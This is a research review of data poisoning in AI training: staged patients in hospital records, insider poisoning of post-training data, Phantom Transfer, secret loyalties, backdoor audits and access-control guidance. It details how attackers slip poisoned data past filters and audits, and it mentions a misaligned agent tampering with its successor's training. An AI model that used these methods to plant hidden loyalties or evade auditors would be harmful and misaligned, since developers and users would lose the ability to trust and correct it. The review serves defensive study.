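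Abtahi and colleagues describe the European Health Data Space as a system for federated learning on the records of about 450 million people. They say the European Commission must adopt the system's detailed rules by March 2027, and they want those rules to require protection against hostile participants.

### Staged patients

In another of the eight scenarios, a well-funded group of outsiders recruits 200 to 500 people to make appointments across a hospital network over 12 to 18 months and give doctors scripted medical histories. AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes, record the histories accurately. The network later trains diagnostic models on its records. These visits make up less than 0.1% of the training data, but Abtahi and colleagues think the visits could make the models worse at recognising illness in a chosen group.

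The recruits don't need accounts on the hospital's systems. Doctors and scribes unknowingly enter the data for them, and the log correctly shows that a trusted clinician entered each record. Provenance checks would find a real person, a real appointment and an accurate note of what the person said. The diagnosis may also be correct. If a healthy recruit describes worrying symptoms, the tests find nothing wrong, and a model trained on these records could learn to take the same symptoms less seriously in other patients.

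Abtahi and colleagues suggest that insurers might want to recruit people to deceive doctors to reduce claims, and that drug companies might do so to promote their products. They put the cost at $100 to $400 a recruit, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total, excluding the cost of organising the campaign. That seems very little to pay hundreds of people to do this and keep quiet about it. One recruit who talked could expose the scheme. Records of real patients who had the same symptoms and turned out to be ill could also counteract the false ones. The researchers rate their confidence in this scenario as low and say it has no precedent.

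A network could leave recent patients out of its training data until later visits confirm their histories. This would force the attackers to keep their recruits involved for longer, but it would also exclude honest people who rarely see a doctor, so the model might work less well for them.

Someone who can write clinical notes may not need to wait for a model to be retrained to cause harm. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) warns that a note can carry a prompt injection for any AI tool that reads it. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, the paper describes this danger as often more pressing than poisoned training data. A single note could be enough, although the harm would also be easier to trace to that note.

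### Privacy law and cross-patient checks

Each record of a staged visit looks normal on its own, so detecting the campaign would require comparing many patients and noticing, for example, that hundreds of new patients gave similar histories. Privacy laws make hospitals cautious about such comparisons. Of these laws, Abtahi and colleagues mainly discuss HIPAA, which protects health information in the US, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

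Abtahi and colleagues describe a legal paradox in which a hospital needs a legal basis to analyse patients' visits together, but the evidence that would justify the analysis may come only from the analysis itself. Anti-discrimination law also makes it risky to treat some patients as suspicious, especially if the attackers have recruited from one demographic group. They say most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

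The same researchers say that both laws allow data processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. A hospital would have to write a formal monitoring procedure, document its reasons and avoid discrimination. They call these requirements "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and add that this is their interpretation and not legal advice. Their claim that privacy law delays detection is therefore about how cautiously hospitals behave, and they don't measure the delay.

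Yeng and colleagues report that Norway's code of conduct for health care already requires organisations to store and protect access logs for security reasons. These logs could help identify an employee who changes images, but not an outsider who gives a doctor false information.

The legal risk probably depends on what the hospital does with a suspicious record. Refusing to treat a patient because software flagged their record would be dangerous and possibly unlawful, whereas leaving the record out of a training set has no effect on that patient's care. Analysts could also work with coded records and ask to see names only if they could not explain a pattern.

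False alarms would still cause harm. During a flu outbreak, hundreds of people honestly describe the same symptoms in the same month. If the hospital removed every unusual cluster of records, it could lose data on a real outbreak or on a group whose symptoms differ from the textbook. The model might then fail those patients, which is the result the attackers intended.

### Several models in place of one

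Abtahi and colleagues' main proposal for detecting poisoning is MEDLEY, a system that runs several different models on each case and shows staff where they disagree. For the pneumonia detector, it would compare the current version with the previous two and with models from other companies. If the current version differed from the rest mainly on one group of patients, radiologists would investigate.

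Two of the researchers had developed MEDLEY before they wrote the paper. Nobody has yet tested it in a prospective clinical trial, and the researchers acknowledge that its computing requirements, number of alerts and false-positive rate are unknown. They note that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. At a similar rate, models reading 100,000 scans a year would disagree on thousands of them without any attack, so MEDLEY is meant to look for changes in the usual pattern of disagreement.

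Slow poisoning could make comparing model versions less reliable. If staged patients arrive over 18 months and the hospital retrains its model every six months, earlier versions may already have been trained on some of the poisoned data. Models from other companies would be a better check, provided they were trained on different records.

Wan and colleagues tested a simpler defence, removing the training examples that are hardest for a model to fit. They had to discard 6.3% of the data to remove half the poisoned examples. This cut the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 35.2% and reduced ordinary accuracy by 3%. In a hospital, the hardest examples to fit may include rare diseases and unusual patients, so a specialist would need to review them before anyone deleted them.

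## An insider who poisons post-training data at an AI company

Someone who prepares post-training data at an AI company usually knows which model will use it and may be able to read the code that checks it, whereas a hospital technician who stores altered X-rays rarely knows how or when a model will learn from them. Banerjee and Aarne argue that this knowledge and access give AI company insiders an advantage. They call poisoning public pre-training data a "spray and pray" operation, because outsiders can't control what happens to their text after they publish it. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so changing it usually requires inside access. Exceptions include users' votes on answers and public fine-tuning datasets.

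Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly, because companies expect strangers to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from insiders. The two cite no evidence for this, and post-training datasets are small enough for people to read a fair part of them. An insider who knows the training schedule has a firmer advantage. Later training on clean data can weaken or deactivate a backdoor, so the insider can poison the last stage, when little clean training remains.

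### What it is worth to read the filters

An AI company's filters are programs that delete suspicious records before training. An insider who can read the filters knows what they delete, while outsiders have to guess. An insider who can also run the filters can test a record before adding it.

An example in Banerjee and Aarne's report makes it possible to estimate what this knowledge is worth. If an attack needs *k* poisoned documents in the training data, and the filter removes a fraction *c* of them, the attacker has to plant

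*k* / (1 − *c*)

Banerjee and Aarne assume, following Souly and colleagues, that an attack succeeds if 250 poisoned documents reach the training data. An attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them, and 250,000 if the filter catches 99.9%. An insider who can write documents that always pass the filter needs to plant only 250.

The model in this example is trained on 100 trillion tokens, so even 250,000 documents would be about 0.0003% of the text. The example is only illustrative, since Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor in much smaller models. It also assumes that the filter never deletes harmless text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would delete a trillion tokens of good text.

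An insider may also be able to damage the filter by replacing it with a worse one or corrupting its training data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing the filter with planted records that it should catch. These tests can reveal damage, but not whether someone has read the filter. They also suggest dividing the filters among several teams to limit what any one person can read. They concede that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who still understand the whole system.

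### A preference hidden in 52,000 short answers

Even a filter that nobody has read or tampered with may miss poisoned records that contain nothing recognisable. Draganov and colleagues designed their Phantom Transfer attack to test this. Their harmless-looking answers made other models express fondness for Ronald Reagan.

Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that the effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that, when they do, one sufficiently small training step on any text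 the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. An attacker relying on this effect would therefore need a teacher built on the same base model as the victim's.

Phantom Transfer doesn't have this restriction. Draganov and colleagues used Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions, and had a teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, write new answers. The apparent aim was to teach a student model to be concise, and GPT-4.1's average reply on a standard set of prompts did fall from 273 characters to about 33. The hidden aim was to make the student favour Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. To conceal this, the researchers deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the subject. They also had another model rate each answer three times for signs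 of fondness for the subject, and kept only those that scored zero every time.

They then asked each student 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite...", about religions, presidents, leaders or countries. The strict measure was how often the student named the chosen subject. A broader measure also accepted closely related answers, such as Christianity in place of Catholicism. The researchers also asked about least favourites, to check whether the student had merely learned to name the subject more often. The table gives the strict measure, first for data written by Gemma and then for data written by GPT-4.1.

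| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% / 96% | 84% / 92% | 16% / 2% | 44% / 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% / 20% | 76% / 42% | 65% / 0% | 46% / 62% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62% / 10% | 92% / 34% | 18% / 0% | 34% / 10% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 42% / 40% | 74% / 68% | 2% / 2% | 10% / 28% |

Student models trained on clean, equally short answers named the subject at most 2% of the time. The average success over all 32 poisoned runs was 44%. Draganov and colleagues give it as 51%, which is the average for the 16 runs with Gemma's data. Data from GPT-4.1 failed to pass on affection for Stalin, and the researchers suspect that the model refused to play the part of someone who loved him.

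The individual percentages are rough. The broader measure counts every answer the strict one counts, yet it sometimes came out lower, once by 16 points. This can happen only if the two measures were calculated from separate sets of answers, so gaps of that size between runs may be due to chance.

The poisoned students also lost some general ability. After training on Gemma's clean answers, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. After training on Gemma's poisoned answers, it scored between 23% and 36%. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. A developer with a clean version of the dataset for comparison would have noticed that something was wrong, but one without it might have blamed the low scores on the short answers.

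### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues count 11 defences that act on the data before training, including a control that deletes a random tenth of the records. Two check for words that appear too often, and two use a model to judge each record. Each pair has a basic version and an "oracle" version, in which the defender knows far more than a real one would. The oracle word check compares the poisoned data with a clean version of the same dataset, and the oracle judge is given the name of the subject and a description of the attack. Another defence uses a model to reword every answer. Four more convert each record into a list of numbers and look for statistical oddities. The last is a classifier that the researchers trained on real poisoned records.

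The word checks and judges caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. The basic versions wrongly removed 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did little better than deleting records at random. The same kinds of check caught every poisoned record in an older dataset that had a visible trigger word, so poor design alone does not explain the low catch rate.

In models trained on the resulting data, the attack's average success rate was 48% after the oracle judge and 36% after rewording, compared with 56% after random deletion. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the classifier cut the success rate for Stalin from 65% to zero, but left it at 56% for Reagan and about 35% for the other two subjects. A real company could not count on a defence this good, because the classifier had been trained on examples of the attack it was meant to stop.

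These datasets were wholly poisoned, so a filter that removed 5% of the records left only poisoned ones. The filter's failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work at a company that has a few bad records among many good ones.

### Who could supply that much of a dataset

In a separate test with Catholicism, the researchers mixed poisoned answers with clean ones. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. Adding clean data does help against this attack, provided the company has enough data it can trust.

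An outsider who slips a few hundred pages into a crawl is therefore an unlikely culprit. The attack suits someone who controls a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, such as a data vendor, the publisher of a popular public dataset or an employee who runs the job that generates the answers. The employee wouldn't have to edit 52,000 records, because the instructions given to the teacher affect all of them, much as shared code could affect many training jobs at ByteDance. Having a second person approve the finished records would achieve little, because that person would see only correct, short answers. The second person needs to approve the teacher and its instructions.

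A company that makes its own data can regenerate the answers from instructions it has checked. A company that buys data has to either rely on the vendor's account of how the answers were made or reduce the vendor's influence. Buying equal amounts from five vendors would limit each to 20% of the dataset. That should weaken the attack, but the experiments don't show what share would be safe.

The attack's success also depends on the subject the attacker chooses. Draganov and colleagues tried to make Gemma models of three sizes express admiration for each of 30 public figures. With the largest model, the attack worked well for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, but it changed the success rate by less than ten percentage points for 19 of the 30, including Pablo Picasso and Angela Merkel, for whom it had no effect. Figures for whom the model already expressed admiration tended to be easier targets,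 particularly in the smaller models. This method might not work for an insider who wanted a model to favour an obscure company.

Most of the planted traits were simple preferences, such as a favourite president, which are far from acting on a president's behalf. However, the researchers also got one model to claim to be conscious in 56% of tests, compared with 16% after clean training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) went further, using ordinary subliminal learning to pass on a backdoor, a better ability to count letters and a tendency to hack in a test environment for AI agents. It concludes that these results prove such transfer is possible, but warns that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

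Nobody fully understands why Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from the web, so the same word choices are faintly linked to the same subject in all of them. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more choice of words, carried the preference much better than prompts with few possible answers. But when the researchers pushed the teacher towards a subject by altering its internal activity, its answers praised the subject openly and the students mostly picked up less of the preference. The researchers call this result confusing.

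### Audits of the finished model

If the data looks clean, a company can still audit the model trained on it. Draganov and colleagues audited student models they had trained to like Reagan. One method was Petri, an automated tool in which one model tests another in conversation and a third scores the result. On Petri's ten-point scale for "needs attention", the poisoned students scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the standard settings and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4, so the scores did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean one.

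Asking each model questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. GPT-5 judged whether the answers suggested tampering. It flagged all four poisoned students in every evaluation, but also flagged the unpoisoned model 30% of the time. It rarely identified what had been done. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma-3, and never for the other two students.

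The researchers then made a version with a trigger, in which hints of Reagan in a prompt made the model more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. Half of the 50,000 training records were poisoned. Direct questions still raised suspicion about Gemma-3 in 80% of evaluations, but only 20%, 10% and zero for the other three student models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The questions never exposed the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't mention Reagan is unlikely to see the behaviour.

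A company that has the model's parameters can examine them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes two main methods of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast, but it works best on small models when the analyst has clean models for comparison, and the signs of a backdoor are harder to detect among a large model's many parameters. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off bad behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing power, and a language model has far too many possible inputs to search them all. It also cannot detect a planted preference that has no trigger.

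Reese and colleagues add that models can develop "natural" backdoors from misleading patterns in unpoisoned data, such as cows that always stand on grass. A positive scan therefore doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the data, and it would be unfair to discipline an employee on that evidence alone. A company also can't be sure of repairing the model, because Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem.

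Egan and colleagues have a newer method for finding a planted trait without knowing what it is. It needs several datasets from the same teacher, on different tasks. The company fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each and records how the parameters change. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets, the method looks in the direction

*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ Δ̄

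Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ shrinks whatever differs from task to task, such as skill at coding or summarising. A hidden preference should be much the same in every dataset, so it remains. The company then amplifies the change in the remaining direction and reads what the model writes. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven kinds of task, this amplification made models mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

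This method could suit a company that buys many datasets from one vendor. It would help less against an employee who poisons a single dataset, because the company would have nothing to compare it with. The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The tests covered only animal preferences and used a teacher and student that shared a base model.

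### Secret loyalties

An insider may want to make a model secretly loyal, which goes further than giving it a favourite religion. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or one of the AI developer's own executives.

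*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a paper summary, distinguishes loyalties by how broad they are. A narrow loyalty resembles a backdoor because the model takes a fixed action when it meets a particular signal. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation to help the principal and decide for itself how best to do so.

Researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties into models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. They did this in about 70% of new conversations with such users. They almost never did it for a different politician or when the user's views didn't fit.

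Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal its loyalty, with 30 attempts for each. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, every attempt failed, even if the auditor knew which kind of user would set off the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts. An auditor could work through a list of likely principals, but each extra condition to try multiplies the number of tests.

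Checking the data worked much better than it had against Phantom Transfer. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate a random sample of 100 for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The sample would have contained only about three poisoned conversations at that share, so finding one was a fair result, and one is enough to start an investigation. Detection was easier here because the conversations openly encouraged violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data might escape the monitor.

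The two attacks also require different kinds of access. Lamerton and Roger cut the poisoned share of training from 12.5% to 3.125% while keeping the number of exposures to a poisoned conversation at about 48,000. At the lowest share, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of suitable conversations. An attacker therefore might not need to control most of a dataset, but would need to add many records. By comparison, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. An employee who can add only a few records a day could create the simple backdoor but would be unlikely to manage the loyalty.

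No published experiment described here has produced a broad loyalty, and nobody is known to have deliberately planted even a narrow one in a commercial model. Kwon and colleagues mention Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker. The case illustrates what a loyalty might look like from outside, but it is not evidence of tampering.

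Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the planning ability and awareness of their own situation that a broad loyalty requires, but might soon acquire them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts in AI research. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to models it helps build. The evidence for all this comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Lamerton, Roger, Draganov and Banerjee all co-wrote the paper by Kwon and colleagues, so agreement between these works is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

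### Executives and junior staff

The person who benefits from a secret loyalty may be in charge of the controls against it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security rules, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as support. These are reasonable precedents for senior people abusing unchecked power, although none involved tampering with an AI model.

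An executive who doesn't handle training data would normally need help from someone who does, and that person might refuse or report the request. Requiring two people to approve changes makes a refusal or report more likely, though less so if both depend on the executive for their jobs. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Under such a rule, nobody would be allowed to change training data just because of their rank.

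Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and few people watch what they do. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders overall as moderately likely attackers, behind governments, partly because insiders risk prosecution. That risk may deter insiders less than it seems, because to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge no court has tested whether US computer-misuse law covers an employee who corrupts a model through access the company granted. US espionage law does clearly cover an employee who acts for a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a misaligned AI agent with access to the pipeline could tamper with the training of its successor.

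### Outsiders with inside knowledge

An attacker can also combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's methods. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives trick employees of an AI company into giving up their credentials and use the accounts of several pre-training engineers to study the data filters. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned code designed to pass those filters. The company collects the code in the usual way and trains a programming agent on it. The agent adds subtle security flaws when it recognises American software, and nobody finds out for nine months.

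The operatives never change anything inside the company, so two-person approval doesn't stop them. The planted test records still show that the filters work. Provenance records correctly trace the poisoned code to public repositories but contain no sign of the break-in. By the earlier calculation, what the operatives learned could reduce the number of documents they need from 250,000 to 250, although causing subtle flaws in software would probably take far more documents than creating a backdoor that produces nonsense.

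A disloyal employee who described the filters to an outsider would be even harder to detect, because engineers who maintain the filters have to read them. The company could let only those engineers read the files and raise an alarm when any other account opens them. The stolen accounts in the fictional attack belonged to pre-training engineers, so whether an alarm sounded would depend on how many of those engineers needed access.

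Keeping the filters secret also protects a company only temporarily. Outsiders can learn something about them by publishing test pages and later questioning the model, and knowledge of a filter becomes less useful when the company changes it. A company that discovers an intruder in its filter code should replace the filters, even if it finds that no data has changed. It should then run the new filters over everything it has collected from the web since the break-in, including data that the old filters passed.

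## Access control and signed records: the 2025 guidance of six security agencies

Access controls limit who can change data, and signed records show who changed it. In May 2025, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) and the national cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommended both in *AI Data Security*. Their scheme is good at exposing unrecorded changes to files but much less effective against people whose job is to change those files.

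### Intended readers and the six stages

The NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organisations that use AI daily, such as US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. A hospital that retrains a pneumonia detector fits this description better than a company that builds chatbots, although the agencies also give some advice to developers of large models. The guidance is voluntary, and in its announcement the NSA (2025) only "encouraged" organisations to adopt the practices.

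The agencies divide the life of an AI system into six stages, which they take from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and list security tasks for each:

1. Plan and design: model the threats and build in security from the start.
2. Collect and process data: check its integrity and authenticity, encrypt it and control access.
3. Build and use the model: protect the data from tampering and secure the training environment.
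4. Verify and validate: test the model against attacks and check the data again.
5. Deploy and use: apply strict access controls and watch for odd behaviour.
6. Operate and monitor: audit regularly, reassess the risks and delete old data securely.

The agencies list maliciously modified data as a risk at every stage except the first, planning. Planning still affects the risk of poisoning, because that is when an organisation decides who will have write access. The agencies also want organisations to repeat stage four whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and to protect feedback as carefully as training data. A company that trains on "thumbs up" votes would therefore have to sign and log those votes too.

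### The ten practices

The heart of the guidance is a numbered list of ten practices, which fall into five groups.

| Purpose | Practices, with the agencies' numbers | Use against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Establish origin | Choose reliable sources and track provenance (1) | Lets an investigator trace a bad record and find others from the same source |
| Prevent change | Process data on trusted infrastructure (4); store it on certified devices (7) | Makes it harder for an intruder to alter data in processing or storage |
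| Record change | Check hashes (2); sign each revision (3) | Exposes unrecorded changes and links recorded ones to a person's key |
| Limit access | Classify data and control access (5); encrypt it (6); use privacy-preserving techniques (8); erase old drives (9) | Mostly keeps data secret; access controls can also restrict who alters it |
| Reassess | Repeat risk assessments (10) | Can reveal a forgotten account or a new weakness |

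Several of the ten practices protect secrecy more than integrity. Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen drive, for example, but an engineer with permission to edit the data can also decrypt it. The practice on access has a similar bias, because it tells organisations to classify data by its sensitivity and the protection it needs. A company that takes "sensitive" to mean only "secret" would give photographs from public websites the weakest protection, although altering them would harm the dog and parrot classifier as much as altering private ones. The company also needs to classify data by how much damage a change could do.

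The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor stays roughly fixed as the dataset grows, so a company can't rely on extra clean data to prevent backdoors. It may still help against attacks such as Phantom Transfer, which depend on the share of the data that is poisoned.

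### From a corrected label to a training run

Suppose an engineer at the classifier company finds 12 pictures of parrots labelled "dog" among the 10,000 training pictures and corrects the labels, turning version 7 of the dataset into version 8. The agencies' advice implies four steps for a change like this, though they don't work through an example themselves.

The software first computes a hash of each corrected record, covering the picture and its label together. If the records have hashes *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, it then computes a single hash for the whole dataset,

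*D* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ)

where H is the hash function. Changing one label changes that record's hash and therefore *D*. A common function, SHA-256, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so an attacker has no practical way to find a different record with the same one. The agencies also want the company to keep the old records and store each corrected one as a new entry, with a note of the change.

The engineer then signs the revision with a digital signature, which uses two linked keys. The private key, which only the engineer holds, turns *D* and the description of the change into a signature. The public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. An organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to the engineer. The agencies say that the person who made the change should sign it, so a team shouldn't share one key. They recommend signature standards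 meant to withstand quantum computers, which might one day be able to forge the signatures in common use.

In the third step, the software adds the signed revision to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In a common design, each entry *e*ₖ gets a code that depends on the previous entry's code:

*L*ₖ = H(*L*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

Removing or altering an old entry changes every later code. An administrator who controls the only copy of the log could still remove an entry and recompute the later codes, so the company should send each new code to a system that this administrator can't change. The agencies want the log to help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

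Finally, when somebody starts a training run, the software recomputes *D* from the stored files and compares it with the signed value in the log. The agencies tell the organisation to abort the training and audit the whole database if the two values differ. They call this comparison a check of the database's certificate but do not give the details.

The check takes little computing time. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte a second, it can check 10,000 pictures of 200 kilobytes each in two seconds. A collection of 300 terabytes would take one core about three and a half days, or 100 cores less than an hour if the storage could supply the files fast enough.

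Stopping the training may cost much more. A single byte altered by a saboteur or a faulty disk can halt every run until the audit is over. The company therefore needs a protected copy of the last good version to restart from. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* similarly recommends that customers keep versions of both data and models and have a plan for going back to them.

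An append-only store also conflicts with the need to delete data. The agencies accept that an organisation may have to remove old material, but don't explain how to do so without breaking the record. A company could delete a photograph and keep its hash, which preserves the chain but leaves an auditor unable to see the picture. A saboteur could use such deletions to destroy evidence, so they need a signature and a stated reason, as additions do.

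### Signed records of the training itself

The four steps protect stored files but can't catch hostile code that alters the data in memory after the check. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel that extends signed records to every stage from data preparation to release. It uses trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can prove which program they ran. A separate "transparency service" keeps the records, and a customer or regulator can check them against what should have happened. The model's vendor or an independent party might run this service.

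The researchers tested the system by fine-tuning two fairly small language models. They cite another study in which running language models in such environments slowed them by less than 10%, so speed may not be the main obstacle.

Atlas is designed to detect tampering by malicious insiders at cloud providers and at the sites that distribute models and datasets. However, Spoczynski and colleagues trust the transparency service completely and assume that participating organisations manage their keys and access rights well. An insider with a valid key and permission to use it can still do harm. The hardware can prove that the approved program ran, but the proof will be just as valid if a colleague unknowingly approved hostile code.

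### One sentence on insiders

The NSA and its partners mention insider threats once. They write that from the moment an organisation ingests data, it must secure the data against insiders and malicious network activity "to prevent unauthorized modification". Ingestion is the right place to start, because from then on the organisation decides who has access. But malicious insiders often make changes they are authorised to make, as when a labeller, whose job requires permission to assign labels, marks a photo of a dog with a sticker on it as "parrot".

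The agencies then make five recommendations, four of which concern material from other organisations. They advise organisations to verify a dataset before storing it, use content credentials (signed information about a file's origin and edits), seek assurances from model developers and ask suppliers for formal certificates. The fifth recommendation covers secure storage of data the organisation already holds. The certificates offer limited assurance because a supplier would certify only that its data contains no *known* compromised material. A supplier that had never checked could truthfully sign one.

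By comparison, the agencies devote about three pages to poisoned web data, including prices, named datasets and separate remedies for split-view and frontrunning poisoning. They don't discuss collusion, former employees or stolen accounts. Their 22-page guidance explains how to sign a revision but not who should be allowed to make one, and it doesn't name least privilege, role-based access, two-person approval or separation of duties. For general security, it refers readers to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a long catalogue that includes all four.

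### Dividing the right to change data

Under role-based access, an organisation assigns rights to roles, and users get the rights of the role they hold. At the classifier company, the crawler could add pictures but not alter or delete them. Labellers could write labels, data engineers could propose revisions, and the training team could only read approved versions. When an engineer moved to another team, an administrator would change the engineer's role instead of dozens of separate permissions.

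NIST warns that roles can also give people more access than they need. If the role of "data engineer" opens ten datasets and an engineer works on only one, anyone who steals the engineer's account can also reach the other nine. The principle of least privilege calls for narrower roles and regular reviews of who still needs them. NIST applies it to programs as well as people, and recommends logging every use of powerful rights because authorised users may misuse them, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders may take over their accounts.

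NIST calls two-person approval "dual authorization" and presents it as a way to reduce insider risk. Its catalogue lets each organisation choose which actions need this approval. A company could therefore require it for bank transfers and still let an engineer change the training data alone.

To make collusion harder, NIST suggests rotating the people who approve changes. If a team of 20 includes a hostile engineer and one accomplice, and engineers choose their own reviewers, the accomplice can approve everything the engineer submits. If software instead picks one of the other 19 at random, the accomplice gets the revision about 5% of the time. The choice should come only after the engineer has submitted the revision and fixed its hash. Otherwise the engineer could submit harmless changes until the accomplice was picked, and then swap in the poison. Random choice doesn't help when an honest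 reviewer can't detect the poison, as with a clean-label picture.

Approval also takes time, and NIST notes the risk of requiring it when people must act immediately to protect public safety. Elsewhere, the catalogue describes an audited override, which lets named roles bypass a control under defined conditions and records each bypass. This is safer than leaving senior staff with an undocumented way to skip review.

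Separation of duties divides related powers among different people. In NIST's example, the staff who manage access rights don't also manage the audit logs. For training data, a similar rule would prevent anyone who can write data from approving a training run. An engineer with both powers could poison the data, start a run and then restore the clean files, and a later inspection of the dataset would find nothing wrong. If somebody else has to approve the run, that person can see which version it will use and who signed the latest revisions. A team of three may be too small to divide the work this way, and would then have to borrow an approver from another team.

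### The controls against the five actors

The table assumes that each control works as intended and that the attacker can't change the control itself.

| Control | Outsider | Malicious insider | Careless insider | Unwitting contributor | Outsider using a compromised account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | Catches a file swapped after hashing, but not poison already in it | Catches secret edits, but not a revision recorded with a new hash | Catches accidental changes | No help, because the poison was there when the software made the hash | Catches edits unless the account can also record new hashes |
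| Signature | Blocks unsigned revisions, but not poison in a public source | Names the signer, but accepts the poison | Shows whom to ask about a mistake | Names an honest person | Stops the thief if the signing key is kept elsewhere |
| Append-only log | Shows when material from a bad source came in | Preserves evidence | Shows which version to restore | Helps trace the original source | Shows what the thief changed, under the owner's name |
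| Role-based access with least privilege | Keeps outsiders out of storage, but doesn't protect public sources | Limits the damage to the insider's own work | Prevents some mistakes and limits others | Limits how much one person or tool can add | Limits the thief to the owner's rights |
| Two-person approval | Helps if the reviewer can recognise the poison | Stops obvious tampering, but not collusion or invisible poison | Catches visible mistakes | Fails if both people see nothing wrong | Requires a second stolen account or a deceived reviewer |
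| Separate rights to write data and approve training | Little effect | Stops one person from poisoning a run and hiding it | Gives a second person a chance to notice | Little effect | Requires a second stolen account or a deceived approver |

Signatures could have made the leaked tokens that Lasso and Truffle found much less dangerous to training data. A stranger with an engineer's write token could still replace pictures but couldn't sign the new version, so the next training run would stop. This works only if the signing key is stored separately from the token, for instance on a small device that the engineer has to touch. A script that uploads pictures every week can't use such a device, so its key has to be available to the machine that runs it, where a thief may find both the key and the token.

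Unwitting contributors are the hardest case. When an outsider has altered a parrot image, its hash is valid, the labeller's signature is genuine, and two honest reviewers still see a parrot. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which cyber agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, states this limit more clearly than the 2025 guidance. It warns that hashes and signatures do not reveal changes made before publication.

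### Guidance and standards since May 2025

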